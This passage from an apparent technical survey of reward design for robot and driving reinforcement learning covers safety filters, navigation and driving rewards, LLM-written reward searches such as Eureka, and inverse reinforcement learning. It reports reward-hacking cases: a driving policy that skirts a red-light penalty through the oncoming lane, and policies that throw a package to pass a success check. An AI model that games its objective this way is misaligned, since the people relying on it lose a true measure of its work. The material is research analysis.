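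*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a constraint with a penalty. It defines a safety score h, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and requires that h never fall faster than α × h per second. If α is 1, a robot two metres from a wall may approach it at up to two metres per second, but at 20 centimetres it must slow to 0.2 metres per second. During training, a filter replaces any velocity that breaks this rule with the closest one that satisfies it. The reward also penalises the policy for proposing a velocity that the filter has to correct.

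They first trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal among obstacles, then tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts, with these success rates:

| Added during training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy that had never had one, presumably because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. The penalty taught the robot to avoid obstacles by itself. Adding the filter to the penalty made almost no difference in this test, but it helped more when random disturbances affected the robot's motion, raising success from 87.6% to 91.7%. The filter also prevented unsafe moves during training.

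Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid in simulation and ran the real robot without the filter. It steered around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the method stumbled. Yang and colleagues give no success rates for these runs. The method still requires choosing weights, such as the weight of 100 on the safety penalty in the point-robot test.

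### Staged rewards for manipulation

Rewards for manipulation often divide a task into stages, such as reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step while its hand is at a mug, 2 while gripping it and 3 while holding it up. Placing the mug on a shelf earns 20 points and ends the episode. With 150 steps left and γ = 0.99, a robot that keeps holding the mug in the air earns about 234 points, so the best policy never finishes the task. The designer could raise the final reward above 234 points, or let the episode continue and give 4 points per step once the mug is on the shelf.

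Correcting the reward for completing the task may not be enough. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for hovering at a mug and 2 points per step once it has grasped it. If a failed grasp knocks the mug out of reach and ends the reward, trying to grasp increases the expected reward only if it succeeds more than half the time. A robot that succeeds one time in ten early in training will learn to hover, so it never gets the practice it needs to grasp reliably.

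*Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) addresses stalling by changing the reward weights between episodes. It increases the weights for the stage where the last episode ended and reduces the others, within set bounds. The rewards in each stage have to encourage progress to the next one, because increasing a reward for hovering would make the robot hover more.

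### Why designers tune weights in simulation

*TransCurriculum* runs 4,000 simulated robots at once and completes 400 million steps in about four hours on a laptop's graphics processor. At the same 200 steps a second, one real robot would have to walk continuously for 23 days to complete as many. Nine rounds of tuning would take a day and a half in simulation and nearly seven months on the robot. With Seo and colleagues' 15-minute training runs, nine rounds take little more than two hours.

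Real robots also wear out and break, and even the main term of the usual walking reward is hard to compute on them. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, point out that a robot can't measure its body's velocity without external motion capture or a carefully calibrated estimator. They instead reward the robot for following a commanded pattern of acceleration, which an ordinary onboard motion sensor can measure. In simulation, two humanoids learned to walk with this reward from 14 minutes of experience.

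## Rewards for navigation and driving

A robot that has to get somewhere has an obvious measure of progress, the distance left to go. In *point-goal navigation*, a simulated robot starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach given coordinates, such as five metres north and ten metres east. Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, used the standard kind of reward, which has three parts:

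- **Progress.** The robot earns one point for every metre it takes off the remaining route and loses one for every metre it adds.
- **Step cost.** Every step costs 0.01 points.
- **Success bonus.** The robot earns up to 2.5 points for stopping within 0.2 metres of the target, depending on how direct its route was.

The step penalty removes the incentive to pace back and forth. The robot can move forward 0.25 metres, turn by 10 degrees or stop, so moving forward, turning round, moving back and turning round again takes 38 steps. With γ at 0.99, the robot gains about 0.04 points of progress reward from this loop because of discounting, but loses 0.32 points to the step penalty.

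The bonus is 2.5 times the *success weighted by path length* (SPL), a score that Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed for comparing navigation systems. For one episode it is

SPL = S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest route and p is the distance the robot travelled. If the shortest route is 10 metres and the robot takes 12.5, the SPL is 0.8 and the bonus is 2 points. Researchers average the score over many episodes and usually report the success rate beside it, because an SPL of 0.5 could mean perfect routes in half the episodes or routes of double length in all of them.

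A reward built on SPL has SPL's known faults. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that SPL doesn't penalise turning on the spot. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that the shortest route is not always the fastest, so SPL favours tight turns round obstacles even when a wider curve would be quicker. Wijmans and colleagues' step cost partly corrects for this, since turning takes steps.

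### Straight-line and walkable distance

Suppose a U-shaped wall stands between the robot and its target, with the open end facing the robot. The back of the U is 4 metres wide and its sides are 5 metres long. The target is 1 metre behind the back wall, and the robot starts 2 metres outside the opening. If we ignore the robot's width, the distances to the target are:

| Robot's position | Straight-line distance | Walkable distance |
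|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.0 m | 10.1 m |
| Inside the U, at the back wall | 1.0 m | 12.6 m |
| At the open end of a side wall | 6.3 m | 7.2 m |

When the reward is based on straight-line distance, the robot earns 7 points for driving into the dead end and must lose more than 5 to get out. When it is based on walkable distance, the robot loses 2.5 points for entering the dead end and earns 2.8 for heading for the end of a side wall. Anderson and colleagues recommend walkable distance for judging how close a robot is to its goal, because a robot can be beside its target but on the wrong side of a wall.

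Computing walkable distance requires a map. A simulator has one, and *EffiNav* (2026) describes test episodes that come with the target's location and the shortest walkable distance to it. Nobody has such a map of a building the robot has just entered, and with one, an ordinary route planner could handle much of the navigation. Only the reward uses the map, so a policy trained in simulation can run without it. But a robot that has to keep learning in the building where it works would need a map of that building to compute the reward.

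### Point-goal navigation at scale

Wijmans and colleagues trained navigation policies in simulation for 2.5 billion steps, using 64 GPUs for under three days. A real robot taking ten steps a second would need about eight years to take that many steps. The policies reached the target in up to 99.9% of validation episodes, in buildings they had not trained in. The best average SPL (success weighted by path length) was 0.969 in validation and 0.948 on a separate test set.

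Wijmans and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which learned policies did worse than conventional mapping and planning after 5 million training steps, but better after 75 million. The successful robots also had sensors that always gave their exact position and heading relative to the start. Without that information, a robot with a colour camera reached an SPL of only 0.15 after the full 2.5 billion steps. The simulator can compute the same reward in both cases, so the reward is unlikely to explain the drop.

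### Searching for an object

In object search, the robot gets a word such as "sofa" instead of coordinates. In HM3D, a common benchmark, it searches scans of real buildings for six kinds of object. According to *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026), the robot succeeds if it stops within a metre of a matching object, at a spot where it could see the object.

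The robot can't measure its distance to an object it hasn't seen. The simulator has this distance, so a designer can still reward progress during training, but the reward depends partly on luck. A robot looking for a toilet might sensibly check the nearest room first and lose reward because the toilet is at the other end of the house. Over many houses the luck should average out, and the policy can learn where toilets tend to be, but the reward from each episode is a noisy measure of how well the robot searched.

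In a real building, a designer can supply this distance only if they already know where the object is. They could instead reward the robot for covering new ground. Wijmans and colleagues did this for a separate exploration task, giving the robot 0.25 points for each one-metre cell it entered for the first time. This reward requires only the robot's position, but it would keep rewarding the robot for exploring after it had seen the sofa.

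With exact position information, point-goal navigation has been close to solved in simulation since 2019, and recent systems are tested on harder tasks, such as finding an object. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), which uses a general-purpose VLM, finds the object in 81.1% of HM3D episodes. On MP3D, which has larger buildings and 21 kinds of object, its success rate is 51.6% and its SPL (success weighted by path length) is 0.188. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives an average route efficiency of about 0.36 in successful episodes, so the robot often travels much farther than the shortest route. Some of the extra distance is unavoidable because the robot has to search, while the shortest route assumes it already knows where to go.

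Object categories absent from training are also hard. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) reports success rates on such categories of 53.1% for its own system and 54.0% for *ABot-N0* (2026). It attributes its system's low SPL (success weighted by path length) to training routes that encourage a thorough room-by-room search, which finds more objects but lengthens the path. The designers still had to trade finding the object against finding it quickly, but they did so through the training routes instead of reward weights.

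### Letting a computer choose the weights

*Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) automated the tuning of a navigation reward. The reward for driving to a target had six weighted terms: a step cost, the straight-line distance to the target, collisions, turning, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and arrival. The search tried a set of weights, trained a policy for 5 million steps, measured how often the policy reached the target, and used the results to choose further sets. It then kept the best weights and tuned the network sizes in the same way. Training 1,000 policies took 12 days.

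On the training map, the policy found by automated search scored 0.90 on the measure of reaching the target, compared with 0.54 for a hand-tuned policy. In three new buildings, with targets 5 to 10 metres away, the gap was much smaller, at 89% to 86.5%. The automated search also produced smoother driving than the hand-tuned policy, which tended to twirl as it drove even though the robot's laser scanner didn't cover the area behind it.

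The weights are a strange description of the task. A collision subtracts 0.12 points and every fifth of a second subtracts 0.446, so hitting something is penalized as much as a delay of about 0.05 seconds. The search selected these weights because policies trained with them usually arrived, and it did not check in any other way whether they made sense. The reward also still used straight-line distance. Complex fixed obstacles caused most of the failures, and Chiang and colleagues say the policy can't find its way from one room to another, a task they had not designed it for.

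### Rewarding only the arrival

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, stopped rewarding progress along the way. Their four-legged robot had six seconds to reach a target up to 5 metres away, and it earned the task reward only during the last second. At each moment of that second, the reward was proportional to

1 / (1 + d²),

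where d is the straight-line distance to the target. This is 1 at the target, 0.5 at one metre and 0.1 at three metres. Straight-line distance does much less harm here, because the robot can move away from the target first without losing anything. The usual penalties for effort and jerky motion still apply throughout, but they rarely conflict with the task. As long as the robot arrives in time, it can choose the gentlest gait and route.

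This freedom made the first successes harder to find, so Rudin and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the target and removed it once the task reward reached half its maximum. The robot also learned to wait and then sprint at the last moment, because discounting made later penalties for walking count for less. The researchers corrected this by penalising the robot for standing still more than half a metre from the target.

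They also trained a policy that received the same distance reward at every step. The table gives the hardest terrain that each policy crossed with 95% success in simulation.

| Terrain | Reward at every step | Reward in the last second |
|---|---|---|
| Height of stairs | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Width of gap | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Depth of pit | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |
| Length of obstacle to walk round | None | 0.85 m |

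The difference is largest on the obstacles, as we would expect from the U-shaped wall. Rudin and colleagues did not further tune the every-step version, so better tuning might narrow the gaps. Their own reward made training less stable, and changing only the random seed could make a run fail. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) also notes that rewards based on reaching a position generally need extensive shaping before the robot moves smoothly.

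### Eight checks on driving rewards

A driving reward combines progress with penalties for collisions, and a badly chosen weight could cause a death. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these in detail, usually by writing to the researchers, and devised eight checks for a reward function. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a flaw, and the other four only warn of a possible one.

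| Check | What to look for | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19 publications used shaping |
| Order of preference | A higher return for a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rewards tested |
| Risk tolerance | An unacceptable crash rate at which driving still matches staying parked | All 9 rewards tested |
| Loopholes | Trained policies that earn reward through unwanted behaviour | A racing car that always kept to the centre of the track |
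| Missing aims | Outcomes that matter but have no term | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant aims | Two terms that measure the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty |
| Trial and error | Changing the reward until the policy performs well | All 8 groups that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details such as the discount factor or how episodes end | 9 of 10 focus papers |

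A penalty for changing lanes is an example of unsafe shaping because it discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Eight of the focus papers used shaping, but none separated it from the task reward or discussed a guarantee such as the one for potential-based shaping.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. People would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards they could test gave the crash a higher return. They couldn't test the tenth because collisions were impossible in its task. One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. That reward gave one point per metre, so on a one-kilometre route the crash returned about 501 points and parking returned 0. According to Knox and colleagues, the damage from completely wrecking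 the car subtracted 0.00002 points, as much as the car gained by driving 0.02 millimetres.

Completing the CARLA route earned 1,003 points, so the best policy under such a reward would finish safely if it could, rather than crash on purpose. The flaw matters when a safe finish is uncertain, for example in thick fog, because the reward then favours setting out no matter how likely a crash is.

### From a reward to an acceptable crash rate

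The other two rewards ranked parking above crashing, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each would accept. They looked for the probability p of finishing safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

One of these rewards was for turning at an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and it gains 1 point for getting through. A successful turn takes about four seconds and returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit returns −1. This gives

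−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835.

At that probability, the car completes about 5.06 turns per crash, plus the half turn before the crash. Each turn is about 20 metres long, so the car travels 5.56 × 20 ≈ 110 metres per crash. The reward therefore favours driving over waiting if the car crashes less often than once every 110 metres.

The strictest of the nine rewards, from the LeTS-Drive project, set the limit at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. The collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to require driving even as safe as those teenagers'.

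These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Different assumptions would still be unlikely to close such a large gap. One focus paper was about a racing video game, so real-world safety is the wrong standard for it.

Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low. An untrained car that lost 180,000 points at every collision would probably learn not to move, just as effort penalties can stop a legged robot from walking. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or introducing the penalty gradually.

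They also tried to write some of the reward terms and found it difficult. Suppose the reward for progress is the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out, although most passengers would prefer the second. They suggest combining different aims by converting them all to money. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020.

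Tuning by trial and error also carries a less visible risk, which is that the reward may work badly with learning algorithms, training lengths or roads other than the few it was tuned on. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats reward design as a process of repeated revision and describes a way to make each revision more useful. The system proposes road scenes in which the current reward might produce bad driving, so the designer sees failures earlier. In a simplified lane-merging task, this improved the car's behaviour in new scenes more quickly.

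### A simpler driving reward

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replaced the many terms of earlier driving rewards with a single measure of progress. At each step the car earns

(percentage of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T.

Each penalty factor is 1 in normal driving and lower while the car is speeding, for example. Colliding or running a red light ends the episode and sets T to 1 point. The whole route is worth at most 100 points, so the car can't collect reward forever.

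An older reward function, from a system called Roach, rewarded the car for matching a target speed set by hand-written rules. The target was zero at a red light. Some policies learned to wait through the green light too, because they would soon be rewarded again for standing still when the light turned red.

Which reward worked better also depended on the number of samples the algorithm used in each update. With 256 samples, the older reward led to a higher CARLA driving score, 34 compared with 21. With 1,024 samples, the older reward's score fell to 2, while the simpler reward's rose to 38. A designer tuning by trial and error at the smaller setting would have rejected the simpler reward. With even larger updates and 300 million training steps, the simpler reward led to a score of 64, compared with 22 for Roach with its original settings and 73 for a planner with hand-written rules. All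 of these results are from simulation, and the system received the exact positions of other road users.

Jaeger and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues' paper, but their reward fails its parked-car test because a crash halfway along the route scores 50 − 1 = 49 points, while staying parked scores 0. They kept the crash penalty, T, small so that an untrained car would not learn to stay where it was. As a result, the reward gives the car no reason to refuse a dangerous trip. It does give the car a good reason to drive carefully, since a crash forfeits the rest of the route, and this is presumably why their car had far fewer collisions than earlier reinforcement learning systems in the same driving test.

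### Conduct around people

In a simulator, it is fairly easy to detect a collision but harder to detect whether a robot moves considerately around people. Chiang and colleagues tested their robot among as many as 40 simulated pedestrians, and a run would have counted as a success if the robot arrived without touching anyone, even if it had made someone jump aside.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a driving policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it on real roads. Copies of the policy drove all the moving vehicles. Each car earned reward for reaching points along the route and keeping to the lane, and lost reward for collisions, red-light violations and harsh acceleration. The weights on most of these terms were randomised for each car, so the traffic included both careful and reckless drivers. For testing,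 the researchers set these weights to their highest training values.

The policy learned to exploit a loophole in the red-light penalty. The penalty applied when a car crossed a line on its side of the road during a red light, so the car sometimes went around the line through the oncoming lane. This happened in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations examined. A proposed extra penalty for driving through an intersection on red should close the loophole.

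Giving way is harder to put into a reward. The reward had no term for it, and the policy gave way inconsistently. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of 64 test scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalising cars that pass a waiting pedestrian, but a program would have to distinguish someone waiting to cross from someone chatting at the kerb.

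They also report that they have not found a general way to determine whether a car gave way at a junction. Stopping is not a reliable sign, because a car can give way by slowing down early and may stop for other reasons. In 63 scenes with two cars on course to collide, the car on the side road gave way in only 41%. None ended in a collision, but both cars were running the same policy and could rely on each other's reactions.

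Other drivers may not react as a policy's own copies do. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies with a simple reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road, and with a complex one that added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. Under both rewards, the policies had few collisions in traffic made up of their own copies but failed to cope with cars controlled by a standard traffic model, so the added terms did not solve the problem. *SPACeR* (2025) instead bases part of its reward on a model of human driving, so that the policy gets more reward when it drives like a person.

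## Having a language model write the reward

Chiang and colleagues used an automated search to tune the weights of six reward terms for their navigation robot, but people had chosen the terms. A language model can write the terms as well. Given a description of the task and the simulator's source code, it writes the reward function as a short program. The program reads variables such as the gripper's position directly from the simulator, so it runs fast enough to compute rewards for thousands of simulated robots at every step.

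### How the search works

Most of these systems follow *Eureka* (2023), by Ma, Liang and colleagues. Eureka starts from a task description, the simulator's code for that task and a *fitness function*, which measures how well a trained policy does the task. The search then repeats five steps:

1. The language model writes a batch of candidate reward functions.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each candidate.
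3. The fitness function scores every policy.
4. The system adds the best candidate to the prompt, with a summary of how its terms changed during training.
5. The language model uses this feedback to write the next batch.

The final output is the reward with the highest fitness score from any round.

Reward programs from the same batch can lead to very different results. In the button-pressing run that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes, all eight programs ran without errors, but the success rates of the policies they produced ranged from 0% to 89%. The best program had separate terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it, and the language model revised these terms after seeing how each had changed during training.

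In Eureka, the language model writes the reward that guides the robot's training, but a person still has to define the task by writing a fitness function. This function can be as simple as a success rate, because the policy never trains on it.

### Comparisons with expert rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Twenty of the tasks used a pair of human-like hands. Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

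A single task can dominate a normalised average. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which a success-only reward scores 0 and the expert reward scores 1. Across six tasks, Eureka averaged 1.46 and the paper's own method, a successor to Eureka, averaged 2.49. On one of these tasks, opening a cabinet, the expert reward worked so badly that the new method scored 8.1. Without that task, the averages fall to 1.13 for Eureka and 1.36 for the new method, both still better than the expert reward but by a much smaller margin.

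The experts also had fewer attempts than Eureka. Their rewards came with the benchmarks, while Eureka's original settings, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeat in *MLREF*, allow five rounds of 16 candidates, or 80 training runs, all with the learning algorithm used in the final test. Jaeger and colleagues' driving results showed that a reward can do well with one training setup and badly with another, so an expert given 80 training runs might have closed some of the gap.

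Eureka builds each round on the best reward from the round before, even if that whole round was poor. Several successors address this weakness. Chang and colleagues keep the five best rewards found so far and write new candidates from those. Liu and colleagues store individual reward terms and return to the earlier set if a round goes badly. They report improving on strong earlier methods by 25.2% on locomotion and 6.6% on manipulation. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) describes two other successors. REvolve combines and mutates rewards from a population, and RF-Agent searches a tree of revisions.

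It is hard to tell how much these additions help, because each project tends to use its own tasks, language model and training settings. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six methods with equal training budgets. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and no other method was consistently better than the rest. The paper also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped. One was to keep the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the final one. Gains shrank in later rounds, probably because the language model was mostly adjusting weights by then.

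### Adding a visual review of behaviour

Eureka gives the language model only numerical feedback. If pushing a box and throwing it earn similar scores, that feedback doesn't show which one the robot did. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) added a visual review. Its system, RDA, uses GPT-5 as the vision-language model.

GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes candidate rewards with a term for each subtask. After each policy is trained, GPT-5 examines images from three of the policy's attempts, along with the values of the reward terms. It scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. The system keeps the candidate with the highest average score and summarises its recurring failures. GPT-5 then revises the reward and, if necessary, rewords one of the subtasks. The search runs for five rounds.

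One instruction was for a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Early in the search, the robot pushed the package by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on the package a score of 0.5, then reworded it to require continuous contact with both palms. It also multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so a robot with one hand off the package earned almost nothing for pushing it. The policy reached full success by the second round, but its score for following the instruction was then only 0.30. Later rounds raised that score to 0.68.

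Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on 12 tabletop robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench, using the same language model and training budget for both methods. They also trained policies on each benchmark's own dense reward and on a success-only reward.

| Reward | ManiSkill, following the instruction | ManiSkill, success | HumanoidBench, following the instruction | HumanoidBench, success |
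|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Dense, written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success-only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08 for the human-written dense rewards on HumanoidBench, but the individual task results in its appendix average 0.16 and 0.05, as in the table.

The success-only average of 0.17 comes almost entirely from two tasks, pushing a cube and pulling a cube. Random movements probably complete these two fairly often. The robot learned both perfectly but almost never succeeded at the other ten, even after 50 million steps.

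On HumanoidBench, Eureka had the higher success rate but followed the instructions less well. Its policies delivered the package in 95% of attempts, but threw it instead of pushing it. The throws counted as successes because the test checked only whether the package arrived.

The scores for following instructions come from another VLM, GPT-4.1, which rated videos of each policy from 1 to 5. On the basketball task, it gave RDA's policies a perfect score although they never succeeded. Lee and colleagues say the policies failed because the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it. Without this task, RDA's lead over Eureka in following instructions falls from 0.23 to 0.14. RDA also selects its rewards using a VLM's judgement, so it may score well partly by satisfying preferences that the two VLMs share.

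The success rates come from the simulator, so they don't depend on the grader. On ManiSkill, RDA's small lead in success is due to the charger task, where it succeeded 67% of the time and Eureka never did. Over the other 11 tasks, Eureka was slightly ahead, 95% to 92%. A separate test on the charger and package tasks gives better evidence that the visual review helps. Adding it to a version of Eureka raised average success from 55% to 83%, and splitting the task into subtasks raised it to 100%.

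### How generated rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied faulty rewards mostly in a simple grid game. In a typical task, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They describe three kinds of failure:

- **Reward flooding.** Small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One program gave 0.02 points for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles. It completed the task in only about 5% of episodes.
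- **Misread code.** The program confuses the numbers that stand for different actions, for example, or uses a variable that doesn't exist.
- **Weak guidance.** The added rewards are too small to affect learning. This was rarer and harder to distinguish from a failure of the learning algorithm.

In one key-and-door task, the agent succeeded in 2.3% of episodes with a success-only reward. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward in a single attempt, average success rose to 58.3%, but the results varied widely. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained policies on five generated rewards with five random seeds each. They estimate that the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variation in success. A generated reward can also lower success, which fell from 64.4% to 38.2% in a task that involved avoiding lava.

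The language model could then revise its reward up to three times. After a short training run, simple rules checked for signs of each failure, and the model received any warnings along with the results. Success on the key-and-door task rose to 97.6%.

Much of this gain came from better instructions, which the model could have had from the start. In another test, the first prompt described the game's interface in full and listed the common failures. Haiku's first attempts then averaged 79.2%, and those of a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 91.1%. None of the programs misused the interface. Revision still raised the average in five of six combinations of model and task, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

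Automatic warnings can also do harm. One rule triggered a warning of reward hacking whenever the average reward was high and the success rate was low. The simulated running and hopping tasks had no test for success, so their success rate was always zero and the warning appeared in every round. The language model responded by removing useful reward terms. With the same total training, policies on the hopping task scored 525 with the revised rewards and 882 with the simulator's standard reward.

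A search can also choose the wrong reward by comparing candidates too early. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained policy, trained each copy briefly on a different reward and compared the results. While the policy was weak, the ranking was unstable or favoured a dense reward that helped the robot get started. Once the policy had improved, a reward closer to the real task ranked higher.

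Wu and colleagues therefore tried using the two rewards in turn to train an arm to open a cabinet. Policies that started on the dense reward and switched early had a final success rate of 16.3%, against 2.2% for policies that used the second reward throughout. Each figure is an average of only eight runs, which varied a lot. When a language model wrote the rewards, the best time to switch depended on the set of candidates. Eureka's loop trains each policy on one reward from start to finish.

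### Comparing written rewards with reference motions

Reward code isn't necessarily the best way to specify a behaviour, even when a newer language model writes it. In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran a Eureka-style search with GPT-6 Astra, which is much more capable than the GPT-4 version that Eureka originally used. Their 19 tasks for four simulated robots included a bow, a sad walk and a handstand.

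They compared the Eureka-style search with two methods in which GPT-6 Astra first generated a reference motion for the robot to copy. One method kept the motion and the reward fixed. The other let the model revise either or both after reviewing the trained policy. Fifty-seven people rated videos of the results from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.10 for the Eureka-style search, 3.60 for the fixed method and 3.97 for the method with revisions.

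The Eureka-style search did worse than the fixed motions even though it could use three times as much training. But it tried only four rewards per task, far fewer than Eureka's usual 80. GPT-6 Astra also wrote the program that evaluated the policies, so the search may have relied on a poor measure of success. The tasks probably favoured reference motions too, because it is easier to show what a sad walk looks like than to write a formula for one. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra could use any approach, and it created a reference motion for 16 of the 19 tasks. The resulting policies averaged 3.61.

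### What is left for people to do

A language model can do most of the coding and tuning that used to take an engineer weeks or months, but the search for a reward still needs a simulator that contains the right variables. For example, RDA's reward for plugging in a charger can use the exact positions of the charger and the socket. A robot that has to keep learning in someone's kitchen would need a way to measure those positions.

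Somebody also has to write a correct test for success. RDA chooses between candidates by visual score, but its prompts to GPT-5 still include the simulator's success condition and an instruction to add a large reward for meeting it. For the charger, the condition is a position within 5 millimetres of the target and an angle within 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. If the test is wrong, a better search will exploit it more thoroughly. On the humanoid tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also scripted one policy that hopped facing backwards and another that rocked in place, and both earned about as much.

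The same paper provides some evidence that a VLM can replace the success test when the search chooses between rewards. A variant of RDA that never used the benchmark score ranked above all the published methods in the comparison except REvolve. However, this variant relied on visual judgements, which can miss problems such as excessive force.

The search also needs a lot of computing. Each ManiSkill task took RDA about 20 to 40 hours on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, and each HumanoidBench task took 240 to 360 hours. Trying fewer candidates saves time but gives worse results. On the charger and package tasks, average success fell from 1.00 with eight candidates per round to 0.20 with one. A method called CARD reduces the computing needed by checking, before training, whether a new reward ranks stored successes above stored failures.

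Even so, the whole search has to happen in simulation. RDA trains 20 policies for each ManiSkill task, and each policy takes 50 million steps. At ten steps a second, one real robot would need more than three years of continuous motion to complete the search for a single task.

The policies then have to work on real hardware. Lee and colleagues tested RDA only in simulation. Li and colleagues 3D-printed a small gorilla robot that GPT-6 Astra had designed, with some manual corrections. It walked and waved using policies trained in simulation with their own method, which uses reference motions, not with the Eureka-style search. In Eurekaverse, a related project, a language model writes the training environments instead of the reward. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, parkour skills learned this way worked on a real robot.

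A search that selects rewards by simulated success does little to preserve the penalties that make a gait safe for real motors. In Li and colleagues' tests, Eureka-style policies had joint accelerations about five times as high as those of policies trained with revised motions. A designer could add smoothness to the fitness function, but would then have to decide how much success to give up for it.

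## Learning a reward from demonstrations, comparisons and video

Reward code reads variables such as the gripper's position, but a robot in someone's kitchen often has little more than camera images. Designers can instead train a network to compute the reward from those images. A success classifier does this for one task. Newer reward models are meant to work for any task that a person can describe in a sentence. They draw on older methods of inferring a reward from demonstrations and fitting one to comparisons.

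### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with recordings of someone doing a task well and looks for a reward function that would make this behaviour optimal, but many different reward functions would. Suppose a person drives the corridor robot straight to the door. This behaviour fits a reward of 1 at the door, a penalty of 1 per step, or a penalty for turning. It even fits a reward of zero everywhere, since every behaviour then has the same return and is therefore optimal.

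The choice between these rewards matters when conditions change. If someone puts a reception desk in the way, a robot trained with the door reward learns to go round it, while one trained with the turning penalty gets no reward for doing so. Some of the ambiguity can't be removed, because adding a potential-based term to a reward never changes which policies are optimal, so optimal behaviour can't reveal whether the reward contains one.

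Inverse reinforcement learning therefore needs an extra rule for choosing a reward. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main approaches. Apprenticeship learning, from 2004, looks for a policy whose average features, such as speed or distance from the walls, match the demonstrator's. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from 2008, also matches these averages, but otherwise keeps the probabilities of different routes as even as possible. If actions have predictable results, the probability of a route is then proportional to exp(R), where R is its total reward. A route worth 3 points is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as a route worth 1. A reward of zero everywhere would make all routes equally likely, which would poorly explain a driver who went straight every time.

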